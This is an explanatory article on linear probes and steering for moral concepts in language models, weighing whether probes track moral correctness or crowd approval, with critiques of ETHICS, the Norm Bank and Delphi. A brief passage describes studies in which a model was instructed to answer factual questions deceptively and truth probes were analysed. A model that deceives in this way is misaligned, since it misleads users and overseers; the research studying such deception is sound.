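# Probing language models for moral correctness and for conventional approval

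## What a moral probe measures and what it might be tracking

A language model predicts text by turning each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a long list of numbers and passing these lists through a stack of processing steps. For about a decade, researchers have trained small classifiers on the intermediate numbers of neural networks to find out which properties of an input they can recover. In language models they have looked for parts of speech, sentiment, geography and the truth of simple factual statements, and more recently for morality. A moral probe is a classifier trained to separate descriptions of acts that people call right from descriptions of acts that people call wrong. Such probes often score well, but the scores are hard to interpret because the acts that people call right differ from the acts that people call wrong in many ways, and being right is at most one of them.

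### Activations, probes, directions and steering

The steps in the stack are called layers. After each layer the model holds one vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, for every token. This vector is the activation, or hidden state. A small model such as OLMo-2 1B has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each activation. Each layer adds its own output to the vector that it receives, so that, in the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of models, the activation at layer ℓ is

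h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms what is already there. The activation at the last token of a sentence can therefore carry information about the whole sentence. Researchers who want one vector per sentence usually take that activation or average the activations over all the tokens.

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained linear classifiers on activation vectors and named these classifiers "probes". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) counts their work as an early influence on the field. The model stays frozen while the probe learns only a constant and one weight for each number in the activation. The probe's score is w · h + b, where h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is the constant.

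Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and training on labelled sentences had produced the weights w = (2, −1) and the constant b = −0.5. The sentence "She returned the lost wallet" has the activation (1.0, 0.5), so its score is 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. "She kept the lost wallet" has the activation (−0.2, 0.8) and scores −0.4 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −1.7. The threshold is zero, so the probe classifies the first sentence as "right" and the second as "wrong". The usual conversion to probabilities gives the first sentence a 73% chance of being "right" and the second a 15% chance.

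On a sheet of paper, the threshold is a straight line, and the weights (2, −1) are an arrow at right angles to it. That arrow is the direction, and moving an activation along it raises the score faster than moving it the same distance any other way. There are other ways to find a direction. In *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of true and false factual statements, Marks and Tegmark (2023) subtracted the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones and used the difference.

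Steering means adding or removing a direction while the model runs, to see whether its output changes. Adding (1, −0.5) to the activation of the kept wallet gives (0.8, 0.3), which scores 0.8, so the probe now classifies keeping the wallet as right. That change follows from arithmetic alone. The experiment is to run the remaining layers on the altered activation and look at what the model writes. Removing the direction instead means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it. For the kept wallet this leaves (0.28, 0.56), and since 2 × 0.28 − 0.56 = 0, the probe's weights now contribute nothing to the score.

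The method used to find a direction matters more for steering than for classification. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark derived directions from statements about cities and their negations, then added them to the model's activations while it judged false statements about Spanish vocabulary. The difference between average activations on true and false statements moved the model's answers 85% of the way to the answers it gives for true statements. A direction from logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe, moved them 33% of the way. The two directions classified the vocabulary statements about equally well.

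### What high accuracy establishes

If a probe gets 90% of unseen sentences right, the activations contain enough information to sort those sentences, in a form simple enough for a weighted sum to extract. But the percentage alone can mislead, because the text itself may give the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, the score that simple features of the input can already achieve. Garg re-examined four influential probe studies that had reported that language models internally represent where places are, the position in a game of Othello, whether a statement is true, and who the user is. When Garg based the floor on the wording of the input, some of these claims held up, and the wording largely explained the others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also recommends, as a standard check, training the same probe on random labels.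 If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy reflects the probe more than the model.

A probe's accuracy does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds, because a layer can carry information that no later layer uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a model that counts objects in images. In the final layer, a probe could accurately recover the count from the parts of the activations that correspond to the objects, but swapping those parts between images did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same parts did affect the answer, although a probe could recover the count from them only weakly.

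Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar split inside a single truth probe. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions deceptively and broke its activations into thousands of learned features. They ranked these features by how closely they lined up with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

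*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that deleting a probe's direction does not delete the information the probe was extracting, since a new probe can find it again in what remains. If a removal experiment leaves a model's behavior unchanged, the model may be relying on another copy of that information.

Accuracy also does not show what the direction represents, and for moral probes this is the larger difficulty. Suppose that a training set holds a thousand acts, and that most people approve of exactly the acts labelled "right". Labelling the acts by approval would then give the same labels, so training would produce the same weights, and testing on more data of the same kind could not reveal which property the probe tracks. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls this perfect aliasing. In its experiments, truth coincided with the answer that the model had been told to give, and a probe fitted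 to such data could have learned either. Adding labelled examples in which the two differed allowed a new probe to recover the truth almost without error.

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge the same limit in their own study, where they could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" using simple, uncontroversial statements. For factual statements, researchers could in principle separate the two by collecting popular misconceptions, looking up the correct answers, and checking whether the probe tracks the facts or the misconceptions. Morality has no reference work that all parties accept. Steering does not solve this problem either. If adding a direction changes the model's answer from "wrong" to "right", the direction affects the verdict, but the verdict may itself be a report of what people approve of.

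It is unclear what a moral probe measures, partly because its labels mostly come from crowd workers. It is just as unclear with contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels by requiring only that its answers to the "yes" and "no" versions of a question be opposite and confident.

### Five candidate targets

A moral probe that works could be tracking any of at least five things, including conventional approval and a simulated character. Conventional approval is what a given population would say is acceptable at a given time. A simulated character is a speaker or standpoint that the model represents in order to predict or produce text, such as the author of a letter or the helpful assistant in a chat.

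| Candidate target | Test that would tell it from the others |
|---|---|
| Moral topic or vocabulary | Describe the same act in different words, and different acts in the same words. Does the score go with the words? |
| General good-or-bad evaluation | Vary something good or bad that has no moral bearing, such as the weather or the grammar. Does the score move? |
| Approval by a population | Keep the act and change whose opinion prevails around it. Does the score go with the majority? |
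| The view of one simulated character | Keep the act and the surrounding opinion and change the speaker. Does the score go with the speaker? |
| Correctness | Choose acts on which the population and the speaker are mistaken, with wording and pleasantness matched. Does the score go against them? |

One historical act shows how these can differ. In the autumn of 1850, a woman in Ohio hid a man who had escaped from slavery in Kentucky. Under the Fugitive Slave Act, which Congress had passed that September, she faced a fine of up to $1,000 and up to six months in prison. Many respectable people in both the North and the South thought hiding him was wrong, some because they accepted slavery and others because they put the law and the Union first. Abolitionists thought it was right, and often a duty, and almost all readers now agree with them. Suppose that a probe gives a high score to "She sheltered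 a man who had escaped slavery."

The score may come from the kind word "sheltered". "She harboured a fugitive" describes the same act in the language of crime. If the score collapses with that wording, the probe was tracking vocabulary. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The probes reached an accuracy of 0.96, but a classifier given only the words that occurred already reached 0.86. Reblitz-Richardson then wrote harder pairs, in which mild words change the moral status of an act only in context, such as giving the last loaf of bread to a hungry stranger or to a wealthy one. A probe trained on three types of these pairs scored 0.848 on a fourth type that shared almost no contrasting words with them, while the word-only classifier fell to 0.598. So, at least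 in the small model studied, activations carry some information about moral context beyond word choice, though it is still unclear what that information is.

A probe might also be tracking topic, which is an even weaker target than vocabulary. If it learned only to tell moral text from neutral text, it would give a high score both to a sentence about a woman who hides a man escaping slavery and to one about the slave-catcher who drags him back, since both are about morality. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) calls this sort of detection "a low bar".

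General evaluation is broader than morality, since a good deed, a good meal and a good sentence all count as good. To test whether a probe tracks it in the Ohio case, one might add that the evening was warm and the stew excellent, or that the roof leaked and the stew had burned. Neither bears on whether she did right. (Changing whether the man reaches Canada would be a poor test, because on some moral theories the outcome does matter.) Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, give some reason to expect such details to change the probe's score. They had Qwen2.5-14B support or oppose 175 value statements, such as that abortion should be legal, and took the axis along which its activations varied most. Positions on that axis correlated at 0.964 with an axis for whether single words are pleasant or unpleasant, and at 0.995 with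 an axis for whether statements like "a comes before b" are true. The axis is therefore much broader than morality. Part of what it represents may be agreement instead of goodness, since supporting a policy and accepting a fact both involve agreeing, and Lu and colleagues accordingly call it the "Valence-Assent Axis".

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, found this mixing in models' answers as well. They wrote 68 sentences in which moral quality and number of grammatical errors varied independently. Human raters' moral and grammar ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but many open-weight models' ratings were correlated. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of an error-free sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, and that of an error-free sentence about paying for clean water at 9.29. Reversing the moral component of the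 activations brought the grammar ratings closer to the human ones. The same model's moral ratings, however, correlated with human moral ratings at 0.97 and hardly responded to grammar. A direction in the activations can thus affect judgments unrelated to morality and still rank acts much as people do.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) adds that a prompt ending in "is morally" combines a moral subject, a request for a judgment and the cue word "morally", so a component that affects the answer could be responding to any of these.

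A probe that tracks approval could be tracking the approval of different populations. On its own, the sentence about the woman gives no date or place. A high score matches the views of most readers now and of abolitionists in 1850, but not respectable opinion in Charleston that year. If the sentence appears in a passage about Charleston at that time, a probe that tracks local approval should score it lower, while a probe that tracks present-day approval or correctness should give it about the same score as before.

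To test whether the probe tracks the simulated character's view, we can put the sentence in a letter and vary the writer. In one version the writer is a federal marshal, and in the other a Quaker minister. Both live in the same Ohio town in the same month, so public opinion around them is the same. If the score changes with the writer, the probe is tracking the writer's view. The minister can also remark that all the neighbours condemn the woman, so that the character's view and the population's view conflict within a single text.

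Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, ran a comparison of this kind for facts instead of morals. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical figures and character types, and used a truth probe to score claims now known to be false, some of which the character would have believed and some of which the character would have rejected. After training on in-character answers, the model gave the character's identity as its own 98% of the time. Yet on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, the claims the character believed had risen by only 0.05, so the probe was mostly not tracking the character. Role-play still had a small effect, raising the scores of believed claims relative to those of rejected claims for all 15 characters. These results don't establish whether moral probes are equally steady, since a model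 may hold one view of the solar system across characters but no single view of right and wrong.

If the probe tracks correctness, and if hiding the man was right, the score should stay high when the act is described in the language of crime, takes place under a leaking roof, is set in Charleston, or is reported over the marshal's signature. Passing these tests would distinguish the probe from one that tracks either of the first two targets, the opinion of 1850, or the marshal's opinion, but not from one that tracks the opinion of readers now, who also say that she did right. Distinguishing correctness from present opinion requires an act that most people today approve of but that is wrong, or one that they condemn but that is permissible. Such acts very likely exist, given how often earlier majorities erred. But anyone who names one takes a side in a live moral dispute, and a critic on the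 other side will interpret the same score as a mistake. It is also an open question whether learning to predict human text leads a model to represent correctness in addition to what people say about it.

A probe can track several of these targets at once. Its score is a weighted sum, so its direction can put some weight on kind words, some on pleasantness and some on what most people approve of. In a test from the table, the score may then move part of the way, and the useful result is how far it moves.

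### What "correct" could mean

Philosophers disagree about what would make it correct that the woman did right. According to moral realism in its usual form, it is a fact whatever anyone thinks, and the respectable majority of 1850 was mistaken about it in the way that people have been mistaken about the planets. According to another family of views, correctness depends on human judgment under ideal conditions, so an act is right if people would approve of it once they were fully informed, impartial and had thought it through. This ties correctness to approval, but no survey has recorded that kind of approval, so the third and fifth rows of the table are closer on this view but still distinct.

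A third family of accounts holds that there are no moral facts. On this view, the fifth row contains nothing for a probe to detect, and a probe that sorts acts well must be tracking one of the other four targets or something else. Some philosophers who hold this view still say that the woman did right, but they mean to express a commitment of their own rather than report a fact. Probe experiments cannot decide between these accounts. Here, "moral correctness" means what is in fact right or wrong on whichever account one holds.

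## Crowdsourced moral judgments as training labels

Researchers usually train moral probes on public datasets whose labels come from paid online workers or forum users. The people who built each dataset decided whom to ask, what to ask and which answers to discard, and those decisions limit what the probe can learn.

### ETHICS

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) presented ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 scenarios, in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. For most of it they hired English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and had them pass a test before writing anything.

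Of the five parts, the one on commonsense morality is most directly about whether an act is wrong. Workers wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. For justice, they wrote reasonable and unreasonable grounds for treating someone differently, and a ground counted as reasonable if one could easily imagine an ordinary person saying it. The part on deontology (the ethics of duties and rules) covers excuses for refusing a request and the duties that come with a role. For example, a teacher should give students feedback but need not cook their dinner. For virtue ethics, workers matched characters to traits such as honesty. For utilitarianism, they ranked situations by how pleasant a typical American would find them, with eating a sour apple above eating a detergent pod, so a probe trained on these rankings would learn pleasantness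 despite the part's name.

Hendrycks and colleagues then discarded examples that people disagreed about. Five new workers relabelled each example on justice, deontology and commonsense morality, and it stayed only if at least four agreed. A character trait stayed only if all three raters agreed on it, and a pleasantness ranking only if a majority of seven did. The longer commonsense cases came from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. A post needed at least 100 votes, with 95% of them for the same verdict, and the researchers removed highly political or sexual posts regardless of the vote. They also avoided divisive topics, such as mercy killing and capital punishment, from the start. The Japanese counterpart, *JETHICS* (2025), also excludes examples on which evaluations split.

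Filtering out disputed cases makes sense for a benchmark, because we can see that a model has failed at something if it cannot tell that kicking a dog is wrong, without first settling disputes about euthanasia. But nearly every remaining label is one that a large majority of the people asked would give, so the data provide almost no way to distinguish approval from correctness.

The dataset's own description is inconsistent about whether the labels represent moral correctness or conventional approval. According to the abstract, models "predict widespread moral judgments", while the passage on commonsense morality presents the task as testing knowledge of what should be. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested the language model GPT-3 on justice and deontology, they asked it whether most people would believe a statement reasonable. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language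 Models* (2024) goes further and describes commonsense morality as concerned with "moral correctness" rather than existing moral beliefs, a description that nothing in the labelling procedure supports. The same paper also describes the category as anchored in societal norms.

ETHICS includes safeguards against probes that track only vocabulary, the weakest of the candidate targets. Workers wrote many examples of right and wrong conduct in nearly the same words, and a separate hard test set contains the examples that two small models most often got wrong. A classifier that only averaged word vectors scored 62.9% on the ordinary commonsense test and 44.0% on the hard one, where guessing gives 50%.

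Hendrycks and colleagues also had ten workers in India relabel each short commonsense test item. The Indian majority agreed with the existing label 93.9% of the time, and the researchers suspected that misread idioms explained many of the mismatches. That figure may be weaker evidence of agreement between countries than it seems, because a filter had already removed items that North American and British workers disagreed about.

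### Social Chemistry, Moral Stories and the Norm Bank

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, drew on several other datasets to compile the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. They used it to train Delphi, a language model that answers free-text questions about conduct. Delphi outputs "It's good" for "helping a friend" and "It's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news".

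Most of the Norm Bank comes from Social Chemistry 101, which contains 104,000 situations from two Reddit forums, a corpus of short stories and the advice column "Dear Abby", along with 292,000 rules of thumb that crowdworkers wrote about them. Each rule pairs a judgment, such as "it's rude", with an action, such as "running the blender at 5am". The format elicits social norms of every kind, so the dataset includes rules about both early-morning noise and cruelty.

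For Moral Stories, each crowdworker received a norm from Social Chemistry and wrote a short narrative with one action that follows the norm and one that breaks it. "Immoral" in this dataset therefore means "breaks the supplied norm", whether or not the worker thought the norm was good. If a worker in 1850 had received the norm "You should obey the law", the immoral action could have been an Ohio woman hiding a man who was escaping slavery.

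A smaller source, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, contributes social media posts that crowdworkers rated for offensiveness. Jiang and colleagues used only the short commonsense scenarios from ETHICS, leaving out its Reddit cases and its other four parts. They kept the judgments from all these sources unchanged and applied no agreement filter of their own, so the Norm Bank includes judgments written by a single worker and lacks any dissent that the original makers removed.

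The figure of 1.7 million overstates how many separate judgments people made. Jiang and colleagues used templates to enter the same action as a statement, as a question, and again with its situation or the person's intention attached. An action from Moral Stories can appear in six forms, so the 144,000 entries from that source represent about 24,000 actions. If every action from the other sources also appears in all its listed forms, the 1.16 million free-form entries represent about 290,000 actions. Most of the remaining entries are rules of thumb from Social Chemistry, paired with automatically reversed versions such as "it is rude to protect the feelings of others".

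Jiang and colleagues released this data as a record of what the workers thought, without endorsing any judgment as correct. But in 2021 they wrote that Delphi predicts "the correct judgment" for 92.8% of unseen examples. The later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports the same 92.8% as the rate at which Delphi's predictions match the crowdworkers' labels. The later wording is accurate, and it also applies to a probe trained on this data.

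### Whose views the labels carry

The 2025 article describes the workers behind the Norm Bank as mainly educated, white and American. To test how much Delphi reflected their views, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave it three questionnaires that psychologists use on people. They rewrote the items as statements that Delphi could classify as good, bad or discretionary, and wrote up to ten versions of each because small changes in wording altered the output.

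Delphi's answers ranked personal autonomy above religious purity and community. Among five moral concerns, care and fairness ranked highest and loyalty to one's group lowest. The answers agreed with every statement that all people's welfare counts equally, and with none of the statements that one may harm someone for the greater good. Fraser and colleagues concluded that Delphi's answers reflect the views of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, the sort of people who supplied most of the labels. The labels are a plausible cause, but Delphi also started from a model trained on web text, which has its own slant.

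Delphi's judgments only partly fit an ethics based on autonomy and harm. People who hold such an ethics rarely condemn acts that are merely disgusting, such as a family cooking their dog after a car has killed it, but Delphi condemned all five such acts that Fraser and colleagues tried. It also classified 11 of 16 harmless but odd acts as wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad, which human respondents had rated as strange but hardly immoral. Jiang and colleagues had deliberately included etiquette, citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between moral and conventional norms. The label "wrong" in the Norm Bank therefore covers breaches of etiquette as well as immoral acts.

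An early version of Delphi answered "It's murder" when asked about abortion, and a later version answered "It's acceptable". Fraser and colleagues cite a 2021 poll in which 59% of Americans wanted abortion legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it illegal. A model that gives one verdict per question cannot represent both groups.

Delphi's public demonstration drew criticism within days of its release in October 2021. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi labeled it okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Visitors also got racist and sexist verdicts from it, and the site soon added a disclaimer. The most important objection for probes is in *A word on machine ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), which argues that an average of moral judgments often reflects the majority or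 the status quo and "is not inherently correct".

Jiang and colleagues reply that they never claimed it was, since Delphi only predicts what people judge. They answer critics who call the enterprise hopeless because morality varies so much by saying that scholars in law, anthropology and psychology also find a good deal of agreement between societies. In 2021 they had offered a more ambitious defence, based on the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgments of particular cases and look for the principles behind them. They suggested that if there are objective moral truths, refining and filtering common sense in this way might converge on them, as science grew out of ordinary perception.

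That defence depends on what sort of mistakes people make. If one worker misreads a question and another is in a bad mood, their errors differ and a majority vote removes them, but a prejudice that most workers share survives the vote. Scientists corrected shared errors of perception with instruments and predictions that could contradict what everyone saw, whereas an agreement filter only compares workers' answers with one another. Jiang and colleagues concede that their method inherits shared prejudices, and they cite Rawls's later view that general principles must also correct the judgments.

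Their own test for bias illustrates this. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", and found that Delphi gave the wrong answer to 1.3% of them. To call those answers wrong, they had to assume that every group has every right. They took that standard from the United Nations and their own convictions, not from a vote of crowdworkers.

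### Disputed cases

Filtering for agreement also hides how opinion divides. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) preserved this disagreement in the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which they describe in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected 22,451 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" and had a language model rewrite each one so that it no longer read like a forum post, because a model might otherwise repeat memorised verdicts. They discarded every rewrite that the model still recognised as forum material, which left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma.

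They then asked ten language models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given, and compared how often models and people judged the act acceptable. The best single models differed from people by an average of 25 percentage points. If 70% of people accepted an act, for example, a model might accept it 45% or 95% of the time. The models came close to people when nearly everyone agreed, but the gap for the GPT models grew to about 34 points on the most evenly split dilemmas.

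Some of that growth comes from the measure itself. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would be off by 0.05 where 95% of people agree and by 0.45 where 55% do. Russo and colleagues found that models often settled on one dominant verdict in the hard cases. So the result shows that models fail to reproduce how people divide, not that they side with the minority. It also covers only written answers, and a model's activations could hold a graded estimate of opinion that its verdicts don't show. A probe trained on yes-or-no labels would be poorly suited to finding that estimate, and one trained on the share of people giving each verdict would be better.

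### Why validation can favour the wrong probe

In an invented example, workers judge whether each of 1,000 acts is wrong, and each question has a correct answer. The majority is right about 900 acts and mistaken about 100. An agreement filter keeps 90% of the 900 but only 30% of the 100, because workers disagree more when the majority is mistaken. That leaves 840 acts, each with the majority's label. A probe that tracks majority approval perfectly would match all 840 labels, while one that tracks correctness perfectly would match 810.

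| Items | Kept by the filter | Labels the approval probe matches | Labels the correctness probe matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 810 | 810 | 810 |
| Majority is mistaken | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 840 | 840 (100%) | 810 (96.4%) |

If a researcher wants the correctness probe but chooses by validation score, which is the share of held-out labels a probe matches, they will pick the approval probe. More data of the same kind would only make them more confident in that choice.

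The two retention rates are plausible. If 90% of workers would give the same answer about an act, at least four out of five randomly chosen workers will give that answer 92% of the time. The figure falls to 34% if only 60% of workers would give it.

The filter cut the share of mistaken labels from 10% to 3.6%, but the mistaken labels were also the only items on which the two probes differ. Before filtering, the correctness probe would have scored 90%, ten points behind the approval probe, and a gap that large might have led someone to look at the individual disagreements. After filtering, the gap is only 3.6 points, which is easy to attribute to noise.

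Real probes are imperfect. An approval probe that made random errors on 5% of the items would score 95%, below the perfect correctness probe. A high score on such labels therefore shows neither that a probe tracks approval nor that it tracks correctness.

The example also assumes that there are moral facts to be mistaken about, which some people deny, and that mistakes attract dissent. If nearly everyone shares the mistakes, as nearly everyone in some societies once accepted slavery, the filter keeps 90 of the 100 mistaken labels and does not reduce their proportion.

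Jiang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in the Delphi project when they built a hybrid version that checks Delphi's verdicts against ten general moral rules. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on a set of morally charged trick questions and fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. The loss may only mean that the rules were clumsy, but anyone choosing between the two versions by Norm Bank score would have rejected the hybrid without finding out whether that was the reason.

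Researchers usually score models on morality by how well they match human answers. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compare the model's verdicts with a reference standard, from crowd labels to expert judgments. A method that trains without labels still depends on them if researchers use them to score it. For example, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) test a label-free method against the Norm Bank and ETHICS.

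### Expert labels, reflective labels and easy cases

Expert labels can rule out the view that a probe merely tracks the public's approval, but the probe might still be tracking the experts' approval. Suppose a panel of experts labels all 1,000 acts and corrects 60 of the crowd's 100 mistakes without adding any. Against the panel's labels, the correctness probe scores 96% and the probe that tracks crowd approval scores 94%. The correctness probe scores higher whenever the experts correct more than half of the crowd's mistakes and add none of their own. However, a probe that tracks the experts' opinion scores 100%.

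How much the panel helps also depends on what kind of mistake the crowd made. A doctor can correct a verdict that rests on a medical error, but when the dispute is about principle, experts disagree too. Fraser and colleagues point out that a deontologist and a utilitarian both think it worse to run over four people than one, but disagree about whether it is permissible to run over one person to save four. If the panel drops the cases on which its members disagree, it loses the most informative ones. Snoswell and colleagues argue that where reasonable people can disagree, there is often no single correct answer, which would mean that some of the 1,000 acts should have no label.

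Another proposal is to keep the same workers but improve the conditions under which they judge. They could see the relevant facts, read the best case for each side, wait a day and answer again. This would remove errors caused by misread idioms and careless clicks, along with some effects of wording. It is also closer to what Rawls wanted in 1951, which was considered judgments from competent judges rather than first reactions from whoever was available. Those who define correctness as what people would approve of under ideal conditions can treat the resulting labels as approximating correctness itself, while moral realists can treat them only as better evidence of it.

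But reflection starts from what people already believe. Defenders of slavery before the American Civil War wrote long and careful books, and another day's thought would not have changed many of their labels. The second round does supply items on which first and considered answers differ. Researchers could train a probe on the first answers and test it on those items. If its outputs matched the considered answers, it would be tracking something other than the workers' immediate approval, though that could still be the opinion of more thoughtful writers in the model's training data.

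The last reply is that the filters are useful, because a probe trained only on cases that no serious moral theory disputes, where moral labels are most reliable, might carry over to hard cases. In the invented example, this means training on the 810 items and leaving out the 30. The labels on those 810 items match both correctness and approval, so the two are perfectly aliased again. Which one the probe learns then depends on which is easier to read from the activations.

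ETHICS gives early, discouraging evidence on how well training on clear cases carries over to other cases. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside about 1,000 Reddit cases on which voters had split nearly evenly, and checked whether models trained on the clear-cut cases were less confident about them. On a scale where 50% is chance, the three models scored between 56% and 69%. One model's estimated probability that a narrator was clearly in the wrong for telling a woman to "get her ovaries sterilized to improve the gene pool" rose from 37% to 63% when "advised" became "commanded", a change that might matter morally. For a similar sentence, it fell from 55% to 46% when the woman's name changed from Lauren to Ruth, which makes no moral difference. These models were small by present standards, and larger ones may have learned to judge more consistently from the same labels.

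Hard cases are needed to test whether a probe tracks moral correctness or conventional approval, and someone has to label them. The most informative design would therefore train the probe on uncontested cases, then test it on cases where the crowd's first answer differs from its considered answer or from the experts' answer.

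## Probe studies that find moral directions in activations

### From BERT to representation engineering

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) reported the first moral direction in a transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The transformer was BERT, which Google had trained to fill in missing words. They found it with principal component analysis, which identifies the direction along which a set of vectors spreads out most. The analysis uses no labels for which acts are right.

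They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into several question templates, such as "Should I lie?" A version of BERT adapted to whole sentences turned each question into a vector, and they averaged each verb's vectors over the templates. They used the first principal component of those averages as the moral direction. To score a new phrase, they measured how far its vector lay along that direction, then scaled the results so that "kill people" scored −1.

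The direction accounted for 25.64% of the variation among the verbs, and the next few components had little to do with whether people approve of an act. In an older sentence encoder, the top two components accounted for 12.11% and 7.86%, and no single direction stood out.

For comparison with BERT's scores, 29 students answered 117 yes-or-no questions, some about bare verbs ("kill") and some with context ("kill time"). The human score for an act was the share of students who answered yes. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk took a second survey. BERT's scores correlated strongly with the results of both surveys.

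Human opinion also entered the method earlier, through the choice of verbs. Schramowski and colleagues took them from lists that previous work had ranked from very positive to very negative. Verbs that range from "love" to "kill" will differ a good deal, and the difference may be in approval, pleasantness or both. The more informative result is that the direction also gave sensible scores to longer phrases that weren't used to find it.

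Schramowski and colleagues describe the direction as reflecting the norms of whoever wrote the training text, and add that such models "do not offer a view on what is actually right or wrong". In one of their examples, phrases about having a gun scored negatively regardless of context, which matched the students' answers. People elsewhere might have answered differently, and the same score would then have counted as an error.

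Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, applied the same analysis to the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, which ranks situations by pleasantness. For example, buying a toothbrush with soft bristles ranks above buying one that hurts the gums. They used OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 to turn the scenarios into vectors and kept only the first principal component, a single number. They used the labels only to determine which end of the component was the pleasant one and where to put the threshold. With that number, they identified the more pleasant scenario 73.7% of the time. BERT-large had reached 74.6% after training on all the labelled examples.

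The 73.7% is the best result from many settings, and it came from analysing the differences between paired scenarios. Analysing scenarios singly gave at most 68.4%. A revised version of the paper, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024), reports a best result of 73.9%, this time from single scenarios. Averaged over prompts and model sizes, one component scored between 53% and 63%, depending on the model family and the mode, where guessing gives 50%. With 300 components, the best accuracy rose to 81.84%. So a linear classifier can usually find the information, but the information is only sometimes the most prominent source of variation.

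In addition, the component tracks pleasantness, which is quite different from morality. A probe that ranked situations perfectly by pleasantness would rank eating a delicious stolen cake above eating a stale one that the narrator had paid for.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) directed the model to the concept of interest by placing each ETHICS scenario inside a question about how much of the concept it contained. They took the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. They then computed the differences between the activations of paired scenarios and used the first principal component of these differences as the direction. They used the same part of ETHICS as Freire and colleagues for utility and the commonsense part for morality, both without the labels. In the utility experiments, leaving out the question greatly reduced accuracy.

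Zou and colleagues count the "absence of annotation bias" as an advantage of working without labels, and an important one for extracting knowledge beyond what humans have. For morality, this could help avoid crowd workers' mistakes, but removing the labels from ETHICS does not remove the workers' judgments, because workers also wrote the scenarios and filtered them for agreement. The scenarios still fall into acts the workers approved of and acts they condemned. Freire and colleagues acknowledge this about their own study, counting the choice of dataset as a form of supervision.

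Zou and colleagues also steered the model with the utility direction. They cut 250 scenarios off midway and had LLaMA-2-Chat-13B write the next 40 tokens twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. A separate sentiment classifier judged which continuation was more positive. They repeated this for several ways of fitting the direction. Logistic regression gave the most accurate direction, but adding or subtracting it had little or no effect on the text. The difference between the two classes' average activations did best overall, much as Marks and Tegmark found for truth.

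A sentiment classifier cannot distinguish a more ethical continuation from a more cheerful one, so this experiment is evidence for a direction that represents good-or-bad evaluation, but it does not show whether anything about that direction is moral.

The evidence for the morality direction is more limited. Zou and colleagues used it to monitor a version of the Vicuna-33B model as it wrote. The indicator rose when the model wrote about threatening children with a gun for money, but it also rose on the words "use the gun" in a harmless passage. They suggest that the phrase is strongly associated with immoral behavior. A rise in the harmless passage would be expected if the probe partly tracks vocabulary.

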